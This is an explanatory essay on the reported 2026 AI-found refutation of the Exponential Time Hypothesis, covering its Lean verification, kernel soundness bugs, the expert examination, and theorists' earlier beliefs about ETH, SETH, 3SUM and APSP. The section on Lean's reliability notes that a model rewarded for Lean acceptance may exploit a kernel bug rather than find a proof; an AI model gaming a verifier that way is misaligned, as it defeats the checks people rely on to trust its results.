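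Carlos Toledo, who is also independent of both companies, focused on the definition of a computer. Both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. On the day of the announcements, Toledo pointed out that the argument connecting the two was informal.

The gap was unlikely to contain a fatal error. Standard simulations between the usual models of computation increase running time at most polynomially, which is too little to affect ETH. For example, squaring a running time of 2^(o(n)) only doubles the exponent, so the result is still subexponential. Even so, the step was part of the claim, and Lean had not checked it.

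On 6 November Toledo reported checks that closed the gap for both proofs, along with a machine-checked time bound for the model of an ordinary computer. The technology site ShiftDelete dated outside researchers' work on the same problem to 2 to 5 November.

Toledo's records, which Novaknown summarises, list what the replication left open. Some of the connecting steps are written in prose. The files that passed are modified copies of the companies' own. Claude agents wrote the bridge between the two models. An AI reviewer approved the library work, and Toledo notes that this "is not human approval". Whether the Lean definition of ETH agrees with the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

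Further formalization won't remove the need for people to read the formal definitions, because each new definition has to be read too. But the remaining reading is short and covers concepts complexity theorists know well: what a 3-SAT formula is, what a machine does in one step, and what it means for a running time to be subexponential.

### Could Lean itself be wrong?

Lean's kernel accepted false proofs in 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. An AI system had helped to produce the disproof, and it passed the kernel only because of a bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in one kind of definition, so a proof could establish a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. On 28 July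 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to an example of a few lines and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

The usual defence against such bugs is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. The false Collatz proof had also passed a second kernel, a week-old version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. De Moura concludes that a second kernel is still worth using, since the proof passed both only because each had a separate bug, but that users need current versions of both.

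In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, described another bug in Lean. The bug let a tiny file pass as a checked proof of the theorem in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers had already written a patch.

An ordinary proof was unlikely to trigger the July bug by accident, because exploiting it meant bypassing Lean's normal front end and sending a definition straight to the kernel. AI-written proofs call for more suspicion, because a model that is rewarded when Lean accepts its file may look for a bug in Lean instead of a proof. One of the developers suspected that strong models were the reason people were now finding such bugs. But the developers fixed both bugs before the ETH proofs appeared, so rechecking those proofs in current software protects against both.

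The Xena Project recommends checking four things about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. The website Artificial Wasteland applied the same checks to 26 of its own Lean files in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and in thirteen cases the site claimed more than the files proved. The sample is small and comes from a single site, but it fits the pattern of the ETH case, where the kernels gave the same result and the problems were in what people had written about the theorems.

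### The examination and Anthropic's release

OpenAI approached Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. Novaknown, drawing on reporting in *Science*, reports that the three signed no secrecy agreement and took no payment. They were therefore free to say publicly if they thought the proof was wrong, even though OpenAI had recruited them to examine its own proof.

The first version of the proof was "completely unreadable", according to *Science*, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. OpenAI's model found the algorithm on 16 October and the published manuscript is dated 25 October, so the rewrite must have taken nearly all the time in between.

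When OpenAI published the proof, the three organisers of the examination warned, "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim." People could easily have read their names as an endorsement. Two days later Fortnow told readers of Computational Complexity that OpenAI would partner with "three of my favorite complexity theorists" to verify and study the proof. By then the three had agreed to organise the work, but it had barely begun.

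The examination is public and open to anyone, unlike peer review at a journal, where an editor asks a few anonymous referees for a decision. The examination's weakness is that nobody has a deadline. On 7 November ShiftDelete's headline was still *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). By 28 November the organisers had issued no report and set no date for one. They had proposed an online meeting before the end of the year and were asking colleagues what form it should take. *Science* reported that a conference might follow, possibly in person in 2027.

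Anthropic posted its paper and Lean files for anyone to examine but appointed no outside reviewers. OpenAI's approach gave theorists a place to bring questions and three respected people to organise the answers, while Anthropic relied more on Lean and on readers who chose to look. Anthropic's paper also came out a few hours after OpenAI's, when theorists already had one refutation to study and an invitation to help study it. The examination covers only OpenAI's proof, so a favourable verdict would settle the status of ETH but leave Anthropic's algorithm without an organised human review.

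### How sure were theorists?

Public judgements ranged from flat acceptance to reserve, though nobody in this group said that they expected the proof to fail.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Cook | ETH "is False" |
| 28 October | Lance Fortnow, on Computational Complexity | ETH "is toast" |
| By 28 November | Russell Impagliazzo, to *Science* | "this is not 100% certain" |
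| By 28 November | Holger Dell of the IT University of Copenhagen, to *Science* | "Clearly this is a major breakthrough" |

Fortnow gave this verdict while admitting, "I have not verified the proof myself". A week earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow had described assuming that any new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, but conceded that nobody can do this every time. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in the field, and accepts that a reader must occasionally rely on the authors and on colleagues who have presumably worked through the proof.

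Fortnow had been more guarded about OpenAI's 722 papers. He wrote "if they hold up" in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) on 7 October, even though some of those proofs also came with Lean versions. The ETH refutation had more support by 28 October, including a Lean proof, a second paper from a rival company, and follow-up proofs by O'Donnell and Kintali. According to Cook, Kintali had posted a simplified version on the day of the announcements.

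These are good reasons for confidence, mainly because they would fail in different ways. OpenAI's main method changes the formula and works back from easier cases, while Anthropic's merges the nodes of a network, so a mistake in one would probably not appear in the other. A theorist who rewrites a proof with different parameters has to make the estimates work again. If both papers contained an error that every reader missed, the Lean proofs should have failed.

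Bill Gasarch was more careful. He opened his post of 1 November 2026 on the Computational Complexity blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, by saying he would assume both companies' proofs were correct, which let him discuss the consequences without vouching for the proofs.

The best argument for Impagliazzo's reserve is the history of a proof by another complexity theorist, László Babai. In 2015 he announced a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Experts studied the proof closely and many accepted it. According to Novaknown, it stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott, a number theorist, found a serious error in the analysis of the running time. Babai first conceded a slower bound, then repaired the algorithm within days.

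A month without a reported error is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the ETH proofs are vulnerable to the same kind of mistake because their algorithms save very little time over trying every setting of the variables. With a constant of 1, the announced exponent at 2^10000 variables is about 0.13n. If the analysis had overlooked a factor of √log n, which is 100 at that size, the exponent would be about 13n, far worse than trying every setting. ETH would still be refuted with an extra factor of log log n, as OpenAI's own Lean version shows, but not with an extra factor of √log n.

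Babai's proof had no formal version, however. Lean should catch a running-time error when the theorem it checks includes the running time, as both ETH theorems do. The comparison with Babai is therefore a strong reason not to rely on the printed proofs alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt the Lean proofs. The remaining risks there are errors in the definitions and in the kernel. Szeider's reading makes the risk from the definitions small for OpenAI's theorem, and further checks with current kernels can reduce the risk from the kernel.

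Impagliazzo's words are consistent with all this. Someone who is 99% sure can truthfully say that a result is not 100% certain, and an organiser of the examination had good reason not to announce its outcome in advance. Dell's remark is instead about how much the result matters, and it would remain true if the examination found a repairable gap.

On 28 November Novaknown wrote that "no person has confirmed either proof". That was correct if confirmation means a verdict from the examination. But by then people had rewritten the argument, and Szeider had compared OpenAI's formal statement with the intended result. On the same day Cook reported the refutation by Mazor and Pass, which also lets a sceptic check that ETH is false without trusting Lean or reading either company's paper.

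## How did Russell Impagliazzo and Ryan Williams react?

Impagliazzo had proposed ETH with Paturi, and Williams had publicly bet against its stronger form, SETH. In October 2026, all three signed the cautious letter that opened the examination. Novaknown reports that Impagliazzo later told *Science* he was not yet completely certain.

Joint statements can hide differences of opinion, and the three organisers of the examination came to the proof with different expectations. People who proposed a hypothesis may be slow to accept its refutation, while someone who has doubted a related hypothesis for years may be too quick to accept it. The organisers include both kinds of people, so a verdict that all three sign will be harder to attribute to wishful thinking.

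### How firmly the originators held ETH

Impagliazzo and Paturi presented ETH as an assumption. In *On the Complexity of k-SAT* (2001), the journal version of their 1999 paper, they treated whether k-SAT takes exponential time as an open question, then assumed that it does and worked out what follows.

Their main theorem concerns a number s_k for each k, the smallest exponent per variable that algorithms for k-SAT can reach or approach. If the best possible algorithms for 5-SAT took time 2^(0.6n), for example, s_5 would be 0.6. ETH is the claim that s_3 is above 0. The numbers can only rise with k, because every 3-SAT formula is also a 4-SAT formula, and they approach a limit, s_∞, which is at most 1. SETH is the claim that the limit is exactly 1. Impagliazzo and Paturi proved that, for some constant d above 0,

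s_k ≤ (1 − d/k) · s_∞.

If ETH is true, s_∞ is positive, so every s_k lies strictly below it. The values s_k must therefore keep rising, and k-SAT must keep getting harder, as k grows. OpenAI's theorem makes every s_k equal to 0, which reduces the inequality to the trivial statement 0 ≤ 0.

Paturi had also designed algorithms for the problem, including a very simple one he published in 1997 with Pavel Pudlák and Francis Zane. It goes through the variables in random order and sets each by a coin toss, unless some condition and the values already set leave only one choice. If the formula has a single solution, changing any one variable in that solution breaks some condition that only that variable was satisfying. When the variable comes last among the k variables in that condition, the algorithm doesn't have to guess its value. This happens with probability 1/k, so on average the algorithm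 has to guess only (1−1/k)n of the n variables, and it finds the solution after about 2^((1−1/k)n) attempts. Formulas with many solutions need a longer argument but give the same bound.

The running time is 2^(0.67n) for 3-SAT and 2^(0.9n) for ten variables per condition. Later algorithms were faster, but their savings also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of variables per condition. This pattern is behind SETH.

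The case for ETH was broader. *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?* (2001), by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane, showed that a subexponential algorithm for any one of several problems would give subexponential algorithms for all of them. These problems include 3-SAT, Clique, colouring a network with three colours, and Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every edge. A subexponential algorithm for any of them would refute ETH, so anyone who had tried and failed to find one had unintentionally tested the hypothesis. This is a reasonable argument for ETH, though Gasarch, in an old draft on P versus NP that he published on Computational Complexity, calls this kind of evidence worth noting but "not mathematical evidence".

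In 2016 the two and four colleagues introduced a nondeterministic version of SETH, usually called NSETH, and showed that it would be useful whether or not it was true. A solution is short evidence that a formula can be solved, but nobody knew of equally short evidence that a formula has no solution. NSETH is the conjecture that, for large k, no kind of evidence lets a computer confirm in much less than 2^n steps that a formula has no solution. If NSETH was true, ordinary reductions from SETH could not explain why certain other problems seem hard. If it was false, new lower bounds on the size of circuits would follow.

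NSETH is now false too. An algorithm that solves k-SAT in subexponential time confirms a no without any evidence at all.

### Williams's estimates

Williams is best known for results that most of his colleagues did not expect. Computational Complexity's *Complexity Year in Review* (2025) called his *Simulating Time with Square-Root Space* an easy choice for paper of the year. It proves that any computation of t steps can run in memory proportional to √(t log t). The previous bound, t/log t, dated from the 1970s. For 2^40 steps (about a trillion), ignoring constants, the new result lowers the bound from 27 billion memory cells to fewer than seven million.

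In 2019 the editors of an anniversary volume asked Williams which of the field's big conjectures might be true. He answered with *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, a paper he hoped readers would find entertaining. It includes a table of how likely he thought the conjectures were, as percentages, and four of those estimates are relevant here.

| Statement | Williams's estimate that it is true |
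|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% |
| ETH | 70% |
| SETH | 25% |
| NSETH | 15% |

The estimates have to be in this order to be consistent, because each statement follows from the one below it. The large drop is between ETH, which Williams thought was probably true, and SETH, which he thought was probably false. Even so, his 70% for ETH is lukewarm support for an assumption behind hundreds of papers.

His public objections to other people's claims are consistent with this. In September 2025, Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected a published paper's claim to have proved that SAT takes time at least 2^(δn) for every δ below 1, a statement much like SETH. They said the argument made an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. They called the paper's publication "a complete embarrassment to this journal" in a paragraph that Computational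 Complexity (2025) printed.

The comment criticizes the proof but leaves open whether SAT needs exhaustive search. OpenAI's theorem also doesn't settle this when conditions can be of any length, because it applies to each fixed length k.

### Algorithms that beat exhaustive search

The 2025 dispute also involved one of Williams's algorithms. The paper's authors replied that the algorithm needed exponential space. Allender called this reply misleading because the algorithm uses no more space than time, and its running time is already below the lower bound the paper claimed.

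Williams had been publishing algorithms that beat exhaustive search since 2004. One of the first solves problems in which each condition involves only two variables. It divides the n variables into three groups and draws a point for each of the 2^(n/3) possible settings of each group. It then joins two points from different groups if their settings together break no condition. Each condition involves variables from at most two groups, so any three points that are all joined to each other form a solution.

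Trying all such triples would take 2^n steps again, but fast matrix multiplication can count triangles without listing them. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N^ω steps for a constant ω, so with N = 2^(n/3) the count takes about 2^(ωn/3) steps. For decades nobody knew the value of ω. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is exactly 9/4. This method therefore takes about 2^(0.75n) steps.

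The method fails for 3-SAT because a condition with three variables can involve all three groups, and such a condition can't be checked using only a pair of points. Even for two-variable conditions, the method reduces the exponent by only a quarter.

In 2016 Williams refuted another hypothesis, a version of SETH for Merlin-Arthur proofs that Impagliazzo and others had proposed. In these proofs, an all-powerful but untrustworthy helper, Merlin, sends a proof to Arthur, an ordinary computer that can make random choices. The hypothesis was that Arthur would still need close to 2^n steps to verify that a k-SAT formula with n variables has no solution. Williams showed that about 2^(n/2) steps are enough, even to check the exact number of solutions.

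The example with the conditions "x or y" and "y or z", which has five solutions, is small enough to show how. Merlin treats y as a number instead of a bit and adds up the product of the two conditions over the four settings of x and z. The total is

Q(y) = (1 + y)² = 1 + 2y + y².

Q(0) is 1 and Q(1) is 4, which gives the five solutions. Suppose Merlin lies and sends 1 + 3y + y², which would give six. Arthur picks a number at random, say y = 10, and does the addition himself, getting 1 + 10 + 10 + 100 = 121. Merlin's polynomial gives 131, so Arthur rejects the proof. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, so Arthur misses a lie only if he picks one of those points.

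Half of the formula's n variables go into the polynomial and half into the sum. Merlin sends about 2^(n/2) numbers. Arthur adds up 2^(n/2) terms to check one random point, then uses a fast method to evaluate the polynomial at the 2^(n/2) points that correspond to actual settings of its variables. With 100 variables, he needs about 2^50 steps instead of 2^100, ignoring smaller factors.

This gave a reason to doubt SETH, because the barrier at 2^n looked less fundamental if coin tosses and an untrusted helper could halve the exponent for every k. It didn't refute SETH, since Arthur doesn't have to find the polynomial, and finding it might still have taken 2^n steps. It gave no reason to doubt ETH, which allows algorithms that take 2^(n/2) steps.

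### What a faster algorithm is worth

Williams had another reason to look for faster algorithms, one that did not depend on believing SETH or ETH was false. In 2010 he proved that even a slightly faster algorithm for satisfiability can show that some other problem is hard. A year later he used this method to prove that NEXP, a large class of problems, has no small circuits of a type called ACC. The proof needed an algorithm only barely faster than exhaustive search, and it settled a question theorists had been stuck on since the 1980s.

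The refutation of ETH also feeds this method. Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola showed in 2015 that if ETH is false, some problems in a class called E^NP need circuits of more than linear size. (E^NP contains the problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(O(n)) with the help of a subroutine for an NP problem.) The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that circuits with at most an gates, for some constant a, can solve every problem in E^NP.
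2. Take a problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in 2^n steps but not in many fewer. A classical theorem guarantees that one exists.
3. Write the machine's run as an enormous 3-SAT formula with about 2^n conditions. An E^NP computation can find any chosen bit of a solution to it, so by the supposition a small circuit can too. Given the number of a variable, the circuit outputs its value.
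4. A nondeterministic machine can guess this small circuit. It then has to make sure that the circuit's answers break none of the 2^n conditions.
5. "Is there a condition that they break?" is itself a satisfiability problem. The unknown is the number of the condition, which has only about n bits, so the question fits into a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to n.
6. A subexponential algorithm answers it in 2^(o(n)) steps. The machine has now solved the problem far faster than step 2 allows, so the supposition is false.

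The theorem that E^NP has no linear-size circuits was conditional until October 2026 and now holds unconditionally. Step 6 uses the algorithm only inside a proof, so it doesn't matter that the algorithm gives no practical speed-up.

In February 2016 a reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) argued that the public wants practically fast algorithms. A commenter who signed as "ryanw", apparently Williams, answered that complexity theory can help to design them but does not exist for that purpose. In his experience, outsiders are fascinated that reductions connect so many different problems, and his example was the link between SETH and edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another). That reduction remains valid whether or not SETH is true, so a person could admire the work built on SETH and still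 give the hypothesis one chance in four of being true.

### Was Williams right?

Ryan Williams was right to doubt SETH, which is false and which he had given a 25% chance of being true. But he had given ETH a 70% chance, so the refutation didn't vindicate a long-standing doubt about ETH, unless "doubt" only means being less sure than most people.

His percentages say more when we split them into cases that exclude each other.

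| Case | Chance implied by the 2019 estimates | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SETH is true | 25% | ruled out |
| ETH is true but SETH is false | 45% | ruled out |
| ETH is false but P ≠ NP | 10% | possible |
| P = NP | 20% | possible |

In 2019, the second case was rated the most likely, in which 3-SAT takes exponential time but k-SAT for large k has a better algorithm than anyone had found. The refutation of ETH ruled out that case. Most theorists now think we are in the third case, which was rated the least likely of the four.

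The last two rows oddly imply that someone who held exactly these estimates, and then learned only that ETH is false, should now think P = NP twice as likely as P ≠ NP. I doubt the estimates are precise enough to support that conclusion, because with P ≠ NP at 90% instead of 80%, the same calculation makes P = NP half as likely as P ≠ NP. Theorists also learned of a particular algorithm whose exponent is only just below n. How far that should move anyone toward P = NP depends on how likely such a discovery was if P = NP and if P ≠ NP, which Williams's four estimates don't cover.

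Someone can also be right about SETH without having the right reasons. Aaronson describes a similar case. Colleagues often told him they were extremely confident that ω = 2, and he was sceptical, though he had no strong argument that ω was larger. It turned out to be larger, and he was right to distrust their confidence, but he hadn't predicted 9/4 or how anyone would prove it.

Both companies' algorithms use ideas that resemble Williams's. OpenAI's algorithm, like Merlin's proof, encodes a count of solutions in a polynomial in one new variable and recovers the count using other values of that variable. But it has no Merlin, so it must compute the polynomial's values and derivatives itself. Anthropic's clique sum with three nodes is the same calculation as Williams's count of triangles, though the algorithm gets its power from using far more nodes. So the refutation supports the general suspicion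 that algebra could beat exhaustive search by more than people thought.

Williams's earlier results are compatible with ETH, since his Merlin-Arthur proofs only get the time down to 2^(n/2) and his triangle method to 2^(0.75n). The AI systems found a way to make the saving in the exponent grow with n until it is nearly the whole of n. Nothing in the earlier work made that likely, and the 70% probability Williams gave ETH suggests that he didn't think it was likely either.

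The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Williams scores 0.70² = 0.49 for ETH. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and one of 95% about 0.90. For SETH, he scores 0.25² ≈ 0.06, far better than a coin toss.

We can also compare forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. Williams gave 30% to ETH being false, while a believer who was 95% confident in ETH gave 5%, so the outcome favours Williams by a factor of six. This is evidence that the believer was overconfident, but not proof, since events with a 5% chance do happen. It also doesn't show whether 70% was the right probability for Williams to give ETH. Three in ten of the statements that a well-calibrated person rates at 70% turn out to be false, so checking calibration takes many statements. ETH and SETH don't count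 as two separate tests, because the same theorem refuted both.

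## What did the Computational Complexity blog and other theorists conclude?

Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch had described their beliefs in prose, whereas Williams had given his doubts as percentages. Some of that prose appeared on the Computational Complexity blog, and some was in a draft that Gasarch didn't publish until the hypotheses in it had been refuted. Between 28 October and 8 November 2026, the two wrote four posts about the refutation or its consequences.

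### Fortnow in 2026 and in 2016

Fortnow's post of 28 October on Computational Complexity is a short guide for readers who know some theory. He calls ETH "toast" in the first paragraph but doesn't dwell on it. He restates the hypotheses, gives the new running time, recommends O'Donnell's paper, lists some bounds that had depended on ETH and SETH, and ends with what the algorithm cannot do.

By then big results had become routine. On 7 October Fortnow had reported on the Computational Complexity blog that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts addressed 372 major open problems. He wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. He opened the ETH post by calling the refutation the week's big news, "though it's only Wednesday".

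The first reader to comment had seen several exponents and wondered which was right. OpenAI's paper contains several algorithms, and the follow-up proofs added more. The same reader proposed a new complexity class for problems that reduce to SAT with only a linear increase in size. The proposal is sensible because the new algorithm speeds up those problems. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had studied such reductions in 2001.

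Ten years earlier, Fortnow had defended theorists' use of unproved hypotheses. Moshe Vardi had published an editor's letter about the "moral hazard" of such hypotheses in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of computing's main professional society. Fortnow replied on Computational Complexity in February 2016 that theorists had no tools for proving strong lower bounds, so they had to assume something. He named SETH, the Unique Games Conjecture and certain circuit lower bounds, and conceded that nobody could be completely confident in them. But he argued that they did point to extremely hard problems, because "computer scientists will not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future".

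He didn't mention ETH, but it is a weaker hypothesis than SETH, so anyone who thought SETH was safe from disproof should have thought ETH was at least as safe.

The prediction that nobody would disprove SETH in the near future held for more than ten years. Inferring from it that a problem is hard was shakier, because researchers can fail to find a fast algorithm that exists. Until October 2026, lower bounds derived from SETH were correct forecasts of what people would achieve, even though SETH was false, because beating one would have refuted SETH and nobody did.

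According to Fortnow, Vardi objected mostly to the press reporting a conditional result on edit distance as if improvement were impossible. Fortnow thought some inaccuracy was acceptable if it brought public interest to the field. Vardi seems to have had the stronger argument, because the claim of impossibility depended on SETH.

### Gasarch's old reasons

On 1 November, Gasarch posted a document on Computational Complexity that he had written about two years earlier. "It's dated, but that's the point," he explains. The document covers why people believed P ≠ NP, ETH and two hypotheses about the problems 3SUM and APSP.

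For each belief, he asks whether many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm, whether a theorem like Cook and Levin's supports it, and whether he believed it himself, which he did for all four.

| Belief | Many failed attempts | Theorem like Cook and Levin's | Status on 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | yes | yes | open |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | yes | no | refuted |
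| APSP needs about n³ steps | yes | no | refuted |
| ETH | yes | no | refuted |

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. The proof encodes a computer's run as a formula whose variables record what each memory cell contains at each step, and whose conditions require the run to start correctly, follow the machine's rules and end in a yes. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, including scheduling, factoring large numbers and finding short proofs of theorems. Gasarch found this a more compelling reason to believe P ≠ NP than the failed attempts, "though it's still not a proof".

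Refuting ETH has no such sweeping consequence, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can enlarge it enough to cancel the speedup, as happens with Traveling Salesman. So theorists could not argue that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would be too good to be true. Gasarch wished for a theorem that would let them make that argument, but doubted that one was possible.

ETH did have some support from equivalent problems, which can be solved in subexponential time if and only if 3-SAT can. Gasarch counts about 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM and a similar number equivalent to APSP. But such equivalences mostly show that more people have tried and failed to find faster algorithms.

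ETH implies P ≠ NP, so P ≠ NP was always the safer of the two claims and would be expected to last longer. That could explain why it is the only belief in the table that has not been refuted, even if Gasarch's distinction plays no part. The table also fits his distinction, since P ≠ NP is the only one of these beliefs backed by a theorem like Cook and Levin's.

Failed attempts to find a fast algorithm are stronger evidence that none exists if researchers would probably have found one that did. Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether a fast algorithm exists. If researchers had a 95% chance of finding it if it existed, their failure should raise the belief that there is no such algorithm to about 95%. If they had only a 20% chance, it should rise to about 56%. Nobody knew which figure was closer to the truth for ETH, but there is now some evidence about which is closer for 3SUM and APSP.

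### How 3SUM and APSP fell

3SUM asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps, but sorting the list first brings this down to n². Take −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 8. To find a triple containing −7, we need two other numbers with sum 7, so we start from the two ends of what remains:

- −3 + 8 = 5 is too small, so we drop −3.
- 1 + 8 = 9 is too big, so we drop 8.
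- 1 + 5 = 6 is too small, so we drop 1.
- 2 + 5 = 7, and we have found −7 + 2 + 5 = 0.

Each pass takes at most about n steps, and there are n numbers to start from.

All-Pairs Shortest Paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network whose links have lengths. For each point k in turn, the textbook method checks whether going through k shortens the best route found so far between each pair. With n points, this takes n rounds of n² checks, or n³ steps.

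The hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower the exponent in the running time by any fixed amount below 2 for 3SUM or below 3 for APSP. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presented algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP when the inputs are integers of moderate size. Anthropic's Claude discovered the underlying algorithm. Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT then simplified and extended it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

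The savings are tiny. Ignoring constants, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n² for a billion numbers, and the new 3SUM algorithm doesn't halve the work until n reaches 2^1250. For APSP, halving the work takes 2^2000 points. But all earlier improvements, including Ryan Williams's previous record for APSP, were smaller than any fixed power of n. The hypotheses allowed improvements of that size but ruled out saving a fixed power of n, as the new algorithms do.

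The same idea solved both 3SUM and APSP. Theorists already knew how to translate the two problems into a question about triangles in a network, which has two large groups of N points and a small middle group of D points. The task is to count the middle points joined to both members of each listed pair, where a pair has one point from each large group. If the links are recorded in two matrices, one N × D and the other D × N, these counts are entries of their product.

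Suppose D = 65,536 and we want one entry in every 256. Computing each of these separately takes about 256N² steps. Computing the whole product takes at least N² steps, because it has N² entries. The new method takes about N²/2 steps, if we ignore constants and N is large enough. It starts from a matrix multiplication algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which built on an identity Arnold Schönhage had published a year earlier. It then leaves out the operations that only contribute to unwanted entries.

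So the ingredients had been in print for more than forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also say in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches and failed, using identities that included the later and better-known Coppersmith–Winograd ones. These two leading specialists failed because they applied the right kind of plan to the wrong identity. This suggests that even if an algorithm existed, the chance of finding it was well below 95%, and it supports Gasarch's low opinion of failed attempts better than anything in his own post.

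The hardness of the triangle problem had looked especially safe because it followed from either the 3SUM hypothesis or the APSP hypothesis alone. Many theorists came to regard the problem as one of the most reliably hard in the area, and, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams put it, "the evidence seemed good". The same reductions meant that a fast algorithm for the triangle problem would refute both hypotheses.

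Both authors write, "We view this as a great success for fine-grained complexity." That field uses reductions to study exact exponents. Researchers had mostly used those reductions to argue that problems were hard, but a reduction is also an algorithm, so one new method now gives faster algorithms for dozens of problems. Gasarch also suggests that we can regard the results as good news, but with less conviction, adding "Yeah(?)".

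Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) soon found another way to solve 3SUM in fewer than about n² steps. Their 17 November paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, gives an algorithm for integers that makes random choices. The same approach works for any odd number of summands, so it also refutes the conjecture that finding five numbers that add up to zero takes at least about n³ steps.

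Gasarch's fallback conjecture is that no algorithm solves 3SUM in less than n^1.5 time or APSP in less than n^2.5. His only argument is that the exponent 1.9992 is close to 2 and that people still think 3SUM algorithms can't get much faster. He expects the new 3SUM conjecture to last "at least until AI gives" an algorithm with exponent 1.499999.

### One belief out of four

"Three of my favorite hardness assumptions had a bad month," Gasarch writes. He counts himself right on one belief out of four, because the Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true.

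That conjecture is about networks in which every point gets one of a fixed set of labels. Each link has a rule that pairs off the labels, so the label at one end determines the label at the other. If some labelling obeys every rule, we can easily find one by trying each label for one point in each connected part of the network and following the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few rules have to be broken. Specifically, he conjectured that for any small ε, given enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some labelling obeys all but a fraction ε of the rules from networks where no labelling obeys more than a fraction ε. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof of the conjecture, with a version in Lean.

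Gasarch's record of one for four reflects less badly on his intuition than it sounds, because the four beliefs did not have equal chances of being proved. Proving the Unique Games Conjecture required a reduction, and theorists have been finding reductions since the 1970s. Proving ETH would have required ruling out every fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which would also have settled P versus NP. Proving that 3SUM needs about n² steps would likewise have required a kind of lower bound that nobody knew how to obtain. In practice, these last two hypotheses could only be refuted or stay open. Gasarch's score includes only beliefs that have been settled, so it leaves out P ≠ NP, which he also believes.

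The three refutations aren't independent either, since the 3SUM and APSP conjectures were refuted together. ETH is still false, but the score doesn't show that theorists' beliefs about hardness are wrong 75% of the time.

### Practical solvers and "Optiland"

In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, posted on the Computational Complexity blog on 4 November 2026, Fortnow told people who hoped that some version of the new algorithm would help solve real SAT problems, "It will never beat CDCL."

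Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) is the method behind most practical SAT solvers. It guesses a value for a variable, works out what the guess forces, and uses each dead end to derive a new condition. An example is the four conditions from the beginning: "x or y or z", "not x, or y", "not y, or z", and "not x, or not z".

1. The solver guesses that x is true.
2. The second condition then forces y to be true, and the third forces z to be true.
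3. The fourth condition forbids x and z from both being true, so the solver has hit a conflict.
4. It traces the conflict back to its cause and adds a new condition, "x is false".
5. With x false, it guesses that y is true. This forces z to be true, and all the conditions are met.

The learned condition removed four of the eight settings at once. In a large formula, a solver learns many such conditions, and each one can keep it from repeating the same mistake in distant parts of the search. Formulas from checking chip designs or software tend to have a lot of structure that this learning exploits, and solvers routinely handle some with millions of variables.

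Fortnow gives no argument for "never", and the claim would be wrong if it covered formulas of all sizes. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, for random 3-SAT formulas with enough conditions per variable, the kind of reasoning CDCL uses almost always needs exponentially many steps to show that there is no solution, so a subexponential algorithm must eventually overtake it on those formulas. But Fortnow was writing about solving problems in practice, where the case for his claim is strong. Szeider showed that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search at any practical size, and CDCL avoids exhaustive search.

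Fortnow's "never" is still a bold claim, since he says in the same post that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. The claim is safe for the published algorithms, but it is a guess for any future algorithm that borrows only part of the idea.

When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems in 2000, theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth seven million, because it could be used to solve the other six. The joke has a sound basis, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, which puts the question "does this statement have a proof of at most this length?" in NP. If P equalled NP, a computer could also find such proofs quickly.

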